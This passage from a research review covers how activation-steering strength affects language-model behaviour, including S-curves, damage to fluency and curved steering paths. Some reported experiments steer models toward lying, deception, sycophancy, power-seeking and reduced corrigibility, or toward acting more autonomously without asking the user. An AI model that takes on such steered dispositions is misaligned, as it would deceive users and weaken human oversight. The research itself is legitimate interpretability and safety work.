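| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 76° |

Doubling the dose from 2 to 4 adds only 0.08 to the component along v but removes almost half of what was left of the original activation. Raising the dose in this range erases more information about the prompt while hardly strengthening the steering.

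*Angular Steering* (2025) makes the same point by treating adding a vector as a rotation, and argues that direction matters more than length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tested this with probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Probes given only an activation's direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance. Length still affected fluency. When the researchers steered strongly and held the direction fixed, letting the activation grow slightly longer reduced the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text) by a factor of up to 1.8.

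Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, at extreme doses, a transformer gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt. Each layer after the steered one normalises its input, so the updates it adds stay within a fixed bound while αv grows with the dose. At a large enough dose, αv outweighs everything else by the last layer, and the final normalisation leaves only the direction of v.

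This limit would explain why agreement with the personas settled at 50% in the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues. Each persona would say Yes to half of the statements and No to the rest, so a model that ignores the statements agrees with the persona half the time, whichever answer it favours.

Normalisation matters much less at the doses that careful experiments use. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, never added more than 6% of the activation's norm. At a dose of 0.06 the formula gives 0.0599, so its output is still almost exactly proportional to the dose. If a curve flattens in this range, the cause is probably the limit on probabilities or something else in the later layers. Plotting log-odds helps to tell these apart, because the limit on probabilities doesn't flatten a log-odds curve.

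Xu and colleagues propose a different cause of the flattening. They suggest that a model's activations normally stay within a small region, and that its later layers learn to process only activations in that region. A large push moves the activation outside it, where those layers work less reliably. A formula based on this idea closely matched their measured curves, but they chose its form partly for convenience, so the match is only weak evidence for the explanation. Normalisation and leaving the usual region could easily both contribute.

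### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. For each concept, they generated 500 texts that expressed it and usually compared these with 500 texts that the model wrote from an empty prompt.

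The rise and fall in the probability of single tokens appeared consistently. Of the eight most likely tokens at a dose of 200, most had peaked at some dose and then declined, while a few had risen throughout. Also as predicted, the loss on a million tokens of web text formed a U-shape around a dose of zero and levelled off at large doses in both directions.

The S-curve for whole concepts held less reliably. At each dose, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were roughly S-shaped, but there were several kinds of exception:

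- Steering an early layer gave erratic curves, and the tokens that came to dominate often had nothing to do with the concept.
- Lying gave less regular curves than joy, and Llama 2 gave less regular curves than the other models.
- In some cases a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of doses, so the text degenerated and the concept disappeared from it.
- When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had wrongly counted as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of it.

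The theory was also poor at predicting which tokens would dominate. The tokens with the highest scores generally did so when the researchers steered the last layer, but not when they steered a middle one. This is unsurprising, because the simplified model has no later layers that could change the effect of steering.

The curves from these tests show how often joy appears as the dose rises, but not how joyful the text is. Under the standard instructions, the judge had to answer yes if the text contained any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. A mildly cheerful reply and an ecstatic one therefore counted equally.

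### Linear gain and quadratic cost

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, put the benefit and the damage into one theory. They measure the benefit as the probability of a wanted answer minus the probability of an unwanted one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They assume that steering shifts the final activation in a direction that separates wanted from unwanted answers by at least some margin. The measure is then at least

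tanh(kα + c)

where c depends on the unsteered behaviour and k on the margin. The function tanh is an S-curve stretched to run from −1 to 1, so this is the same curve as before, now as a guaranteed minimum. Its middle section is almost straight, which is what the authors mean when they say that the wanted behaviour grows linearly.

They measure the damage as the loss of accuracy on questions unrelated to the steering. They assume that steering changes the logits of the possible answers to these questions at random, without favouring right or wrong ones. Suppose two wrong answers are equally likely, and steering raises the logit of one by x and lowers the other by x. Before rescaling, their combined weight is multiplied by the average of e^x and e^(−x), which is about 1 + x²/2 when x is small. The rise always outweighs the fall, so the wrong answers gain weight, by 0.5% when x is 0.1 and by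 54% when x is 1. Since x grows in proportion to the dose, the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the dose.

The simplest version of their formula gives an upper limit on accuracy at each dose. For a question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time without steering, and a noise level in the middle of the range they fitted, the limit is 78% at a dose of 1, 73% at 2 and 57% at 4. It falls by 2 points over the first unit of dose and by 16 points between doses of 2 and 4.

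Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version towards harmful and racist ones. A dose of 2.5 was enough to move the behaviour measure from negative to positive in all four cases, and accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions fell only moderately. Scores on a programming test were also highest near a dose of zero and fell roughly as the theory predicts.

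The shapes of the curves matched better than the constants. Fitting the behaviour curves gave values of k between 0.5 and 3, but estimating k from the activations gave only 0.1 to 0.4. Researchers therefore cannot yet calculate a given dose's effect on behaviour without measuring it.

If the benefit grows with α and the damage with α², halving the dose halves the benefit but cuts the damage to a quarter, so small doses do less damage for the benefit they give. But they may be useless if the behaviour is rare without steering, because the S-curve is nearly flat at its lower end. With a baseline of 1%, it takes 4.6 units of log-odds to reach 50%, and the first unit adds less than two percentage points. By the time the behaviour becomes noticeably more common, the dose may already be large enough to do substantial damage.

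The range of doses that do little damage can also be hard to find. Under Raj's one-point limit on lost test scores, the best permitted dose was zero more often than not, although according to the theory some dose above zero should satisfy any limit on the damage. The smallest doses tried may have been too large, or random variation in the test scores may have hidden such small losses.

### Choosing a dose, and what the theories leave out

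Taimeskhanov and colleagues turn their results into a two-step rule for choosing α:

1. Find the largest dose at which the model still works. Beyond this dose, a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or the output stops depending on the prompt.
2. Within that range, choose the dose that makes the concept most frequent while keeping the increase in loss below a set limit.

This narrows the search, but a search is still needed. The second step suits someone who wants as much of the concept as possible. For a graded quantity, it would make more sense to choose the dose that comes closest to the desired level, within the same limit on loss.

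The rule relies on loss rising slowly when the dose is near zero, which the theory derives by assuming the model is perfectly trained. A chat model has been trained further for other goals, so it may not have the lowest possible loss on web text. Steering it in some direction could lower that loss at first. The measured U-shapes suggest that any such effect was small for the twelve concepts tested, but they do not rule it out for others.

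Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory also covers only the next token. In a longer answer, each steered word becomes part of the text that the model continues. Bigelow and colleagues found that examples in the prompt add to the log-odds, and the model's own earlier sentences may do the same. If so, the curve could be steeper for a whole answer than for a single token.

Wolf and colleagues extend their results to longer answers and graded scores, and find similar curves. But the quadratic decline in performance they describe applies only when the steering is unrelated to the question. That assumption is reasonable when someone steers against racism and tests the model on medical genetics, but much less so for confidence, because a vector that makes a model more confident directly affects whether it answers a factual question or abstains. The effects then need not cancel, and even a small dose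 could raise or lower the number of correct answers in proportion to its size.

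## What do measured dose-response curves look like?

The theory predicts an S-curve that breaks down at large doses. Researchers have measured such curves, but also nearly straight lines, humps, sudden jumps and curves that only fall. Some of this variety comes from the behaviours and models, and some from the doses researchers chose and how they scored the output.

### Nearly straight lines

Some of the straightest curves come from a study of moral values, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They made a difference-of-means vector for each of the five concerns in moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and tested seven doses, from −20% to +20% of the typical activation norm.

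The models answered a questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues scored each answer by averaging all five ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Even a slight shift in the probabilities therefore changed the score, including when the most likely rating stayed the same.

A straight line fitted the scores with an R² of at least 0.90 in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, R² was above 0.97 for care, fairness and sanctity. Loyalty and authority also gave fairly straight lines in this model, but much flatter ones. The slope for authority was less than a fifth of the slope for care, so a control can be very regular and still have almost no effect.

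Even the steeper lines span a small range of ratings. Yu and colleagues report a slope of 1.42 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the rating rises by about 0.6 points from the lowest dose to the highest. The rise is about 1 point in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B and only 0.05 points in its base version. An S-curve would also look straight over such a small range.

The choice of layer also favoured straight lines. Yu and colleagues tried every layer, kept those where a rising line fitted with an R² of at least 0.90, and picked the one with the steepest slope. The figure of 68 out of 70 therefore means that nearly every combination had at least one layer with a straight response, but it is weak evidence about how a typical layer responds.

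They kept the doses small because larger ones could reduce accuracy more. In the 11 models they checked, steering by up to 20% of the norm lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test by at most 2.25 points, while steering by 40% lowered it by 5.2 points in one model. Vectors built from sparse autoencoder features gave steeper slopes in 17 of 20 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, however, those vectors lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points at 20% of the norm, compared with at most 0.6 for the ordinary vectors.

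*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly regular curve in written answers. Hoppe and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B Instruct along probe directions for personality traits such as extraversion. The model responded to questionnaire statements in up to 20 tokens, and GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5. For the three traits they plotted, the rating rose steadily with the dose. They call this relationship linear, but their main evidence is that it is monotonic.

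Their plot leaves out every dose that raised perplexity by more than 50%, so it could not show a fall in the trait at those doses. They also set the top of a slider at the dose with the highest trait score within fixed limits on damage to the text, so the slider leaves out any fall beyond that peak.

### What human readers notice

The sentiment experiments did not show whether a larger dose makes a text more intense or only more likely to have the intended tone. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested this with human readers in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They made vectors for six emotions from labelled Reddit comments and added them at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a modified version of Llama 3 8B. The doses ranged from 0 to 0.35 times the vector, in steps of 0.05.

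The model wrote texts for 19 prompts, such as a request to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s. Each of 190 people read the 48 texts for one prompt, which covered every emotion at every dose. They rated each text from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility. The table shows the average rating of the intended emotion, and how comprehensible readers found the texts steered towards disgust.

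| Dose | Disgust | Fear | Joy | Comprehensibility (disgust texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.57 | 5.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 3.46 | 5.86 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 2.29 | 3.57 | 5.87 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 3.81 | 5.70 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 2.53 | 4.11 | 4.97 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.03 | 4.28 | 4.66 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 4.63 | 3.47 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 3.83 | 2.77 |

Disgust follows an S-curve, with more than 60% of its rise between doses of 0.15 and 0.25. Fear rises twice, with a flat stretch in between. Joy starts higher because the unsteered texts were already fairly cheerful, and it falls at the last dose. Anger and sadness rise more moderately, while surprise falls from 1.47 to 1.18.

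Some of the smaller bumps are probably noise. The unsteered texts were the same for all six emotions, yet their average joy rating varied from 2.39 to 2.57 when the same people rated them again. The dip in fear from 2.29 to 2.17 is smaller than that. Each point is also based on only 19 texts, which adds uncertainty.

A dose that produces a moderate average rating may not produce moderate texts. At a dose of 0.20, the average disgust rating was 3.21, close to the middle of the scale, but the standard deviation was 2.76. Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 7 would have a standard deviation of only 2.0, so many of the actual ratings must have been near the ends. Part of this spread comes from readers disagreeing about the same text, since individual raters agreed only modestly even on disgust.

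Diallo and colleagues also scored the texts with an automatic emotion classifier. For disgust, fear and sadness, its scores had correlations of at least 0.97 with the average human ratings. For anger, the classifier's score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score for the same texts passed 0.5. Human ratings of anger rose from 0.91 to 3.36 at a dose of 0.30. If the researchers had used only the classifier, they might have concluded that anger barely responds to steering.

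Readers also noticed side effects that the classifier mostly missed. Steering towards anger raised their disgust ratings from 0.70 to 2.68, nearly as much as it raised their anger ratings. Steering towards disgust raised their anger ratings from 1.00 to 3.09, but those ratings fell at the highest dose.

Declining comprehensibility limits the useful range of doses. Texts steered towards disgust stayed about equally easy to follow up to a dose of 0.15, but 70% of the total rise in disgust came at higher doses, where the writing was getting worse. Comprehensibility had fallen by 0.13 points at a dose of 0.15 and by 2.36 points at 0.30. This is far more than the fourfold increase expected if the loss grew with the square of the dose, although the loss at 0.15 is too close to the noise for an exact comparison.

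### Rise and fall

The behaviour itself usually declines at larger doses. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate, writing in capitals and imitating Marie Curie. They added difference-of-means vectors at layer 15, scaled by factors of 1 to 20, and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers from 0 to 100.

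The trait scores typically rose at low doses, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell as the dose increased and came close to zero at the largest doses. Coherence averaged 49.3 across all steered answers, compared with about 88 when the researchers instead asked for the behaviour in a prompt. The steered average includes many doses that nobody would choose in practice, so it overstates the damage at a well-chosen dose.

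The paper's results are less consistent on which behaviours respond best. In the sweep over doses, characters and formatting habits peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and faded earlier. In a separate comparison by category, personality traits averaged 90.8 under steering and characters averaged 67.1. Public figures did poorly in both. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person.

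The position of the peak also depended on how many examples went into the vector. For a vegan character, vectors made from more examples peaked and collapsed at larger multipliers. Bas and Novak attribute this to less noise in the vector, which is plausible, but the vector's length may also matter. The difference between positive and negative examples shrank as they added data. If this made the vector shorter, the same multiplier gave a smaller push.

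The hump in the curve can be very narrow. In 2024, Anthropic demonstrated Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one autoencoder feature. The same approach works much less well with an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model hardly mentions the tower until the steering strength reaches about half the typical activation norm. At slightly higher strengths, the text degenerates into strings such as "E E E E" and no longer mentions the tower.

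Even at the best dose, a judging model gave the answers an average of only 0.75 out of 2 for mentioning the tower, with 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. The best dose also differs between prompts. When asked "Who are you?", the model answers as if it were a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produces gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it shows no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentions the tower at 11.

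### Sudden switches and pure suppression

Researchers can count the actions of agents, which use tools as well as writing text. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its weights for each token). In each of 50 scenarios, the model could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

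Yap trained probes for five traits on autoencoder features, converted them into steering vectors and multiplied these by 1, 2 or 3, or by up to 10 for autonomy. The table shows the results for two of the vectors when Yap added them at every token. "Actions" means the average number of tool calls per scenario, excluding questions to the user.

| Dose | Actions (autonomy vector) | Scenarios with no tool call (autonomy vector) | Actions (tool-use vector) | Scenarios with no tool call (tool-use vector) |
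|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | not tested | not tested |

The autonomy vector made the model act more on its own up to a dose of 2 or 3. The effect then weakened, and at 5 the model stopped using tools altogether. Yap calls the curve smooth, but this is hard to tell from so few doses.

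For the tool-use vector, Yap describes a phase transition, meaning an abrupt change to a different kind of behaviour. At a dose of 2, the model made no tool call in more scenarios than it did without steering. At 3, it used tools in most scenarios, and 88% of its calls were web searches. The evidence for this switch comes from a single dose, and whether the switch appears depends on the measure, since the average number of actions rose with each increase in dose.

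Yap's main statistic, a third measure, is an effect size, the change in the average divided by the variation between scenarios. For the tool-use vector, it rose from 0.32 at a dose of 1 to 0.63 at a dose of 2, then fell to 0.39 at a dose of 3 because the variation grew about fivefold. A few scenarios must therefore have contained a great many searches. Depending on the measure, the same runs show a steady rise, a dip followed by a jump, or a rise followed by a fall.

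The vectors for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed behaviour, making the model ask the user less often without taking other actions instead. The risk-calibration probe was about as accurate as the tool-use probe (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). Both came from the same autoencoder at the same layer, and the two vectors had similar lengths. Probe accuracy therefore did not predict the shape of the curve, or even whether steering would produce the intended behaviour.

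*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports an even sharper jump in a much smaller model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Jeong steered an aggressive passage towards calm with doses of 0.5% to 5% of the activation norm, added at every layer. Between doses of 1% and 2%, the probability of anger assigned by an emotion classifier fell from 0.945 to 0.041, while that of joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527.

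The jump may be largely due to greedy decoding. Jeong always used the most likely next token, so a gradual change in the probabilities has no visible effect until a different token becomes the most likely, and then all the text after it can change too. If Jeong had sampled many texts at each dose, the average might have changed more smoothly.

Jeong tested nine models with up to 3 billion parameters, and large doses affected them differently. Gemma 2 2B stayed coherent at 5%. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose from 15 to about 1,870 and the text became incoherent. Gemma 3 1B repeated words such as "contentment", and its perplexity fell because repetitive text is easy to predict. Limiting perplexity, as Hoppe and colleagues did, would not catch this kind of repetition.

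### How measurement can create a shape

A dose-response curve can flatten as scores near the top of the scale, even if the model keeps changing. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b towards 53 traits, at doses from 0 to 2.5 times the steering vector. A judging model scored each trait from 0 to 100. The nine traits related to working as an agent, such as curiosity and focus on goals, all scored at least 70 without steering. Steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3 8B, compared with 21.4 points for general traits such as sarcasm and optimism. In gpt-oss-20b, the gains were 2.4 and 11.3 points.

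Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts mainly on departures from a model's default behaviour. The limit of the scale could also explain their results, because a trait that starts at 90 can gain no more than 10 points. Negative doses would help to separate the two explanations, since a trait at the top of the scale has room to fall, but the experiment included only positive doses.

The emotion classifier that Diallo and colleagues used had the same limitation. Its scores for disgust and fear approached the maximum of 1, while the average human rating never exceeded 5 out of 7. Plotting the classifier's scores as log-odds would have avoided the flattening near 1.

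Yes-or-no scoring distorts curves in a different way. If a text becomes steadily more joyful but is scored yes only above a certain level, the curve jumps from 0% to 100%. The scoring rule can also count a failure as a success. Yap's simple autonomy score gave the model full marks whenever it asked the user nothing, so a model that had stopped using tools scored perfectly. By this measure, the persistence and risk calibration vectors increased autonomy more than the autonomy vector did. The collapse showed up only because Yap also counted the model's actions and the scenarios in which it made no tool calls.

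Averaging across prompts can make abrupt jumps look like a gradual response. Suppose the score on each of five prompts jumps from 0 to 100, at a dose of 1 for the first prompt, 2 for the second, and so on up to 5. Plotted at whole-number doses, the average is a straight line that rises 20 points per unit of dose, although no prompt produces an intermediate score. Researchers who want to show that a level can be adjusted gradually therefore need to plot individual prompts as well as the average.

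Scores from a judge model also reflect the judge's own biases. Bas and Novak acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may score exaggerated answers higher than subtle ones, which would make larger doses look better. Zeng and colleagues checked for judge bias more directly by having gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini score the same steered texts from a third model. The two judges' curves for evil, hallucination and sycophancy had similar shapes, which supports using either judge to compare doses for those traits. However, two language models may share the same bias, and the human ratings of anger show how far off an automatic score can be.

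The choice of doses matters at least as much as the scoring. In the sweep by Bas and Novak, a straight line fitted to all doses from 1 to 20 sloped downwards for most behaviours, because most of those doses were past the peak. Testing the same vectors only up to the peak would have given rising curves. Keeping only the monotonic range, as Bigelow and colleagues did, is reasonable if one intends to use only that range and rechecks it on new prompts and models.

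### What the curves have in common

Many of these results could be parts of the same curve. Very small doses change little, larger ones change the behaviour quickly, and beyond some point the model stops producing sensible text, so the behaviour disappears too. Yu and colleagues stopped before the damage became serious and found nearly straight lines. The human study covered the steep part and the start of the damage, and Bas and Novak went far past that point. Surprise, which never rose, and the vectors that only suppressed behaviour do not fit this pattern.

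The dose at which the curve becomes steep varies between experiments. For the Eiffel Tower feature, the steering vector had to be about half the activation norm when added at one layer. GPT-2 switched from anger to joy at 2% of the norm, but the vectors were added at every layer, so their effects can add up.

The damage often starts well before the behaviour reaches its peak, as it did for disgust, the Eiffel Tower and most of the behaviours tested by Bas and Novak. The autonomy vector was a partial exception, because at a dose of 2 the model took far more actions and its rate of failing to use tools was slightly lower than without steering. But for most vectors, the dose that produces the strongest behaviour is too high for ordinary use, which leaves a smaller range of doses for setting distinct levels.

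None of the obvious measures predicts where the usable range will be. Yap found that neither probe accuracy nor vector length predicted it. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between steering success and how far apart the positive and negative examples were. The number of examples is not a reliable predictor across emotions either. Diallo and colleagues had 814 comments expressing fear and 5,839 expressing surprise, yet fear responded strongly and surprise did not.

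## Does following a curved path give finer control than a straight one?

A larger dose of a fixed steering vector moves an activation further along a straight line. If the levels of a quantity lie along a curve, the line from a low level to a high one misses the levels in between. This could explain some of the jumps in measured dose-response curves, so several papers from 2026 steer along curved paths. Their results are promising for dates and numbers but mixed for behaviour.

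The days of the week are the standard example. A model's average activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the days are evenly spaced. The route around the circle from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, while the midpoint of the straight line is 0.22 from the centre. That midpoint is 0.8 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.2 from Saturday, the furthest day, so it doesn't clearly represent any day. Ordinary text about a weekday would rarely produce such an activation, and later layers may handle it badly.

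The problem grows with the distance travelled. From Monday to Thursday, the curved route is 38% longer than the straight one, but from Monday to Tuesday it is only 3% longer, so a small push in a straight line stays close to the curve.

### Manifold steering

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. (A manifold is a curve or curved surface inside a larger space.) They used simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday, and fitted the curve in three steps:

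1. Record the activations at layer 28 of 32 and compress them to the 64 directions in which they vary most.
2. Average the activations of all questions that have the same answer.
3. Draw a smooth curve, called a cubic spline, through these averages in their known order. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

They fitted another curve in the same way to the model's output probabilities. For each pair of values, they took 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line. They substituted each point for the model's own activation in 16 prompts and averaged the resulting probabilities.

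Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the possible answers.

To measure how natural the outputs were, they took the distance from each steered output to the nearest point on the output curve and accumulated it along the path. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

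−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 if they are identical. A 50–50 split between two days is 0.11 away from a 90–10 split. Lower totals mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far from the standard for natural outputs as the curved path did. The comparison somewhat favours the curved path, because that standard is also a smooth curve through averages in the same order. Between averages, the standard is a guess about what natural outputs look like.

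The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The paths they found matched the fitted activation curve with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

Of the four tasks, the age task is the closest to steering a graded quantity. The distance between two ages along the activation curve correlated at 0.999 with the distance between the corresponding outputs along the output curve. Straight-line distance between activations correlated at only 0.36. Equal steps along the curve should therefore change the output by roughly equal amounts, which a fixed vector rarely achieves.

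### Smooth steps near the output, jumps further back

Layer 28 is close to the model's output, where activations translate almost directly into token probabilities. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted the weekday curve in the same way but steered at layer 2. The output then changed in steps, barely moving near each day and changing quickly between days, and the steps became more pronounced in later layers. The smooth response at layer 28 may therefore come from steering so late and need not mean that the model represents weekdays as a continuum.

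They also tested whether positions between days on the circle had a meaning. One candidate was the time of day, since late Monday is nearly Tuesday. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. It changed by one to two hours when they pushed the activation by the same amount along a separate direction, outside the circle, that distinguishes late from early times.

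Ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between the days either. The activations for each day were widely scattered, but much of the scatter came from context, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained. Because of the shift, a curve fitted to one kind of prompt may be in the wrong place for another, even if its shape is right.

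Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity might behave differently. Wurgaft and colleagues tested one in a small non-language network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering its position along a straight path produced frames where the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, while steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill.

### Learning the path from outputs

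Fitting a spline requires knowing the order of the values in advance. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* by training an encoder network to place activations close together if they lead to similar output probabilities. Their method then finds the shortest path between two activations, as measured by the encoder's distances. It needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but not their order or a label for each prompt.

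On the same four tasks, the learned path was 12 times as natural as the better of the two older methods for weekdays and 2.4 times as natural for months, but less natural than either for letters and ages. It also skipped most of the ages between start and end, passing through 14% of them on average, compared with 95% for the labelled spline. That is a serious defect for someone who wants to select intermediate levels, even though the learned path was much better at making the final age likely.

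The same experiments cast some doubt on the original result. The labelled spline was hardly more natural than the straight line for weekdays (0.1011 against 0.1014) and slightly less natural for months and ages. But neither method steered well in this setup. For weekdays, fewer than 5% of the points on either path made a day of the week the most likely next token. The experiments are therefore a poor test of the spline, though they show that its earlier advantage depends on details of the setup. The comparison with the learned path is also uneven, because the learned path replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the other methods changed only a 64-dimensional part.

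A curved path can still have a single dial. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, which steers image generators, uses this rule:

x′ = x + g(z + α) − g(z)

Here z is the activation's current position along the learned path, and g converts a position into an activation. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that steering along a straight path reduces to adding αw, where w is a fixed vector. Where the path curves, the same α changes the activation differently depending on z.

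### Curved steering of behaviour

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied curved paths to behaviour. Its method uses a polynomial kernel, which in effect adds products of an activation's entries as extra dimensions. For an activation with two entries, x and y, these would include x², xy and y². A straight line in the larger space can be a curve in the original one. The method finds the main directions of variation in the larger space, adds a difference of means there, and approximately converts the result back to the original space. It then restores the part of the activation that those main directions left out.

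The table compares this method with an ordinary difference of means in two small models. The first four rows give the largest gain, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. The other rows give the gain in a judging model's score out of 100. Corrigibility means willingness to accept human correction.

| Target | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
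|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |

Curved steering did better on most of the multiple-choice tests but worse on three of the four writing traits in Llama. The results for corrigibility and rudeness reversed between the two models, so the best method for a trait in one model may not be the best in another.

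These figures provide little evidence about fine control because they measure the largest effect, not how evenly it builds up. A gain of 93 points could come from one sudden jump. The dose also has different units in the two spaces, so some of the weak results for straight steering in Phi may be due to doses that were too small.

Raval and colleagues suggest a way to predict where their method will help. The size of its steering adjustment varies between inputs, and ideally it should be larger for examples further from their counterparts with the desired behaviour. The correlation between adjustment size and this distance was 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, where curved steering did better in Llama. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, where curved steering did worse, and close to zero for humour and excitement.

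Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) come closer to testing intermediate levels in *PersonaManifold*, a study of personalities. They recorded activations for about 2,000 characters in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method moves from one character to another along a smoothed path through a chain of similar characters. They measured how often a step along the path moved a personality trait towards its value in the target character.

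Among the quarter of character pairs with the most curved routes, 69% of steps along the curved path moved the trait in the right direction in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 52% along the straight path. Random movement would give about 50%, so the straight path was barely better than chance. Where the route was nearly straight, the two methods performed about equally.

### Angle and length

The simplest curved path is an arc of a circle, which needs no fitting. Rotating an activation towards the steering vector while keeping its length fixed moves it along this arc. Adding a vector changes both its direction and its length, and the change in length depends on the activation. The table shows the effect of adding the same vector, of length 10, to three activations.

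| Starting length | Starting angle to the vector | New angle | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90° | 45° | 14.1 |
| 20 | 90° | 63° | 22.4 |
| 10 | 120° | 60° | 10.0 |

One coefficient therefore controls two things, and neither changes by the same amount for every token. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva separate them:

new activation = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)u)

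Here r is the activation's original length, s is the steering direction, and u is the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to s. Both s and u are unit vectors. The setting γ is the cosine of the new angle between the activation and s, and β is the new length as a multiple of the original.

Their probes could read each concept from the angle alone, so γ, which sets the angle, is the natural way to control the behaviour. But when they rotated every token's activation to γ = 0.7, an angle of about 46°, and kept its length fixed, perplexity rose sharply and accuracy on a knowledge test fell. Making the activations 20% longer undid much of the rise in perplexity, and the behaviour scores stayed within about 2.5 points. The best length may be greater, since 20% was the largest increase they tried.

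Keeping each activation's length fixed did little harm by itself. When the researchers steered by ordinary addition and then shrank each activation back to its original length, the results hardly changed. The damage appeared when they also forced every token to the same large angle.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation vector has more room for both the concept and the context. This explanation is incomplete, because lengthening the vector leaves the proportions of its contents unchanged, and later layers normalise their input. Another possible explanation is that a longer vector keeps more weight relative to the updates that later layers add, some of which the steering has distorted.

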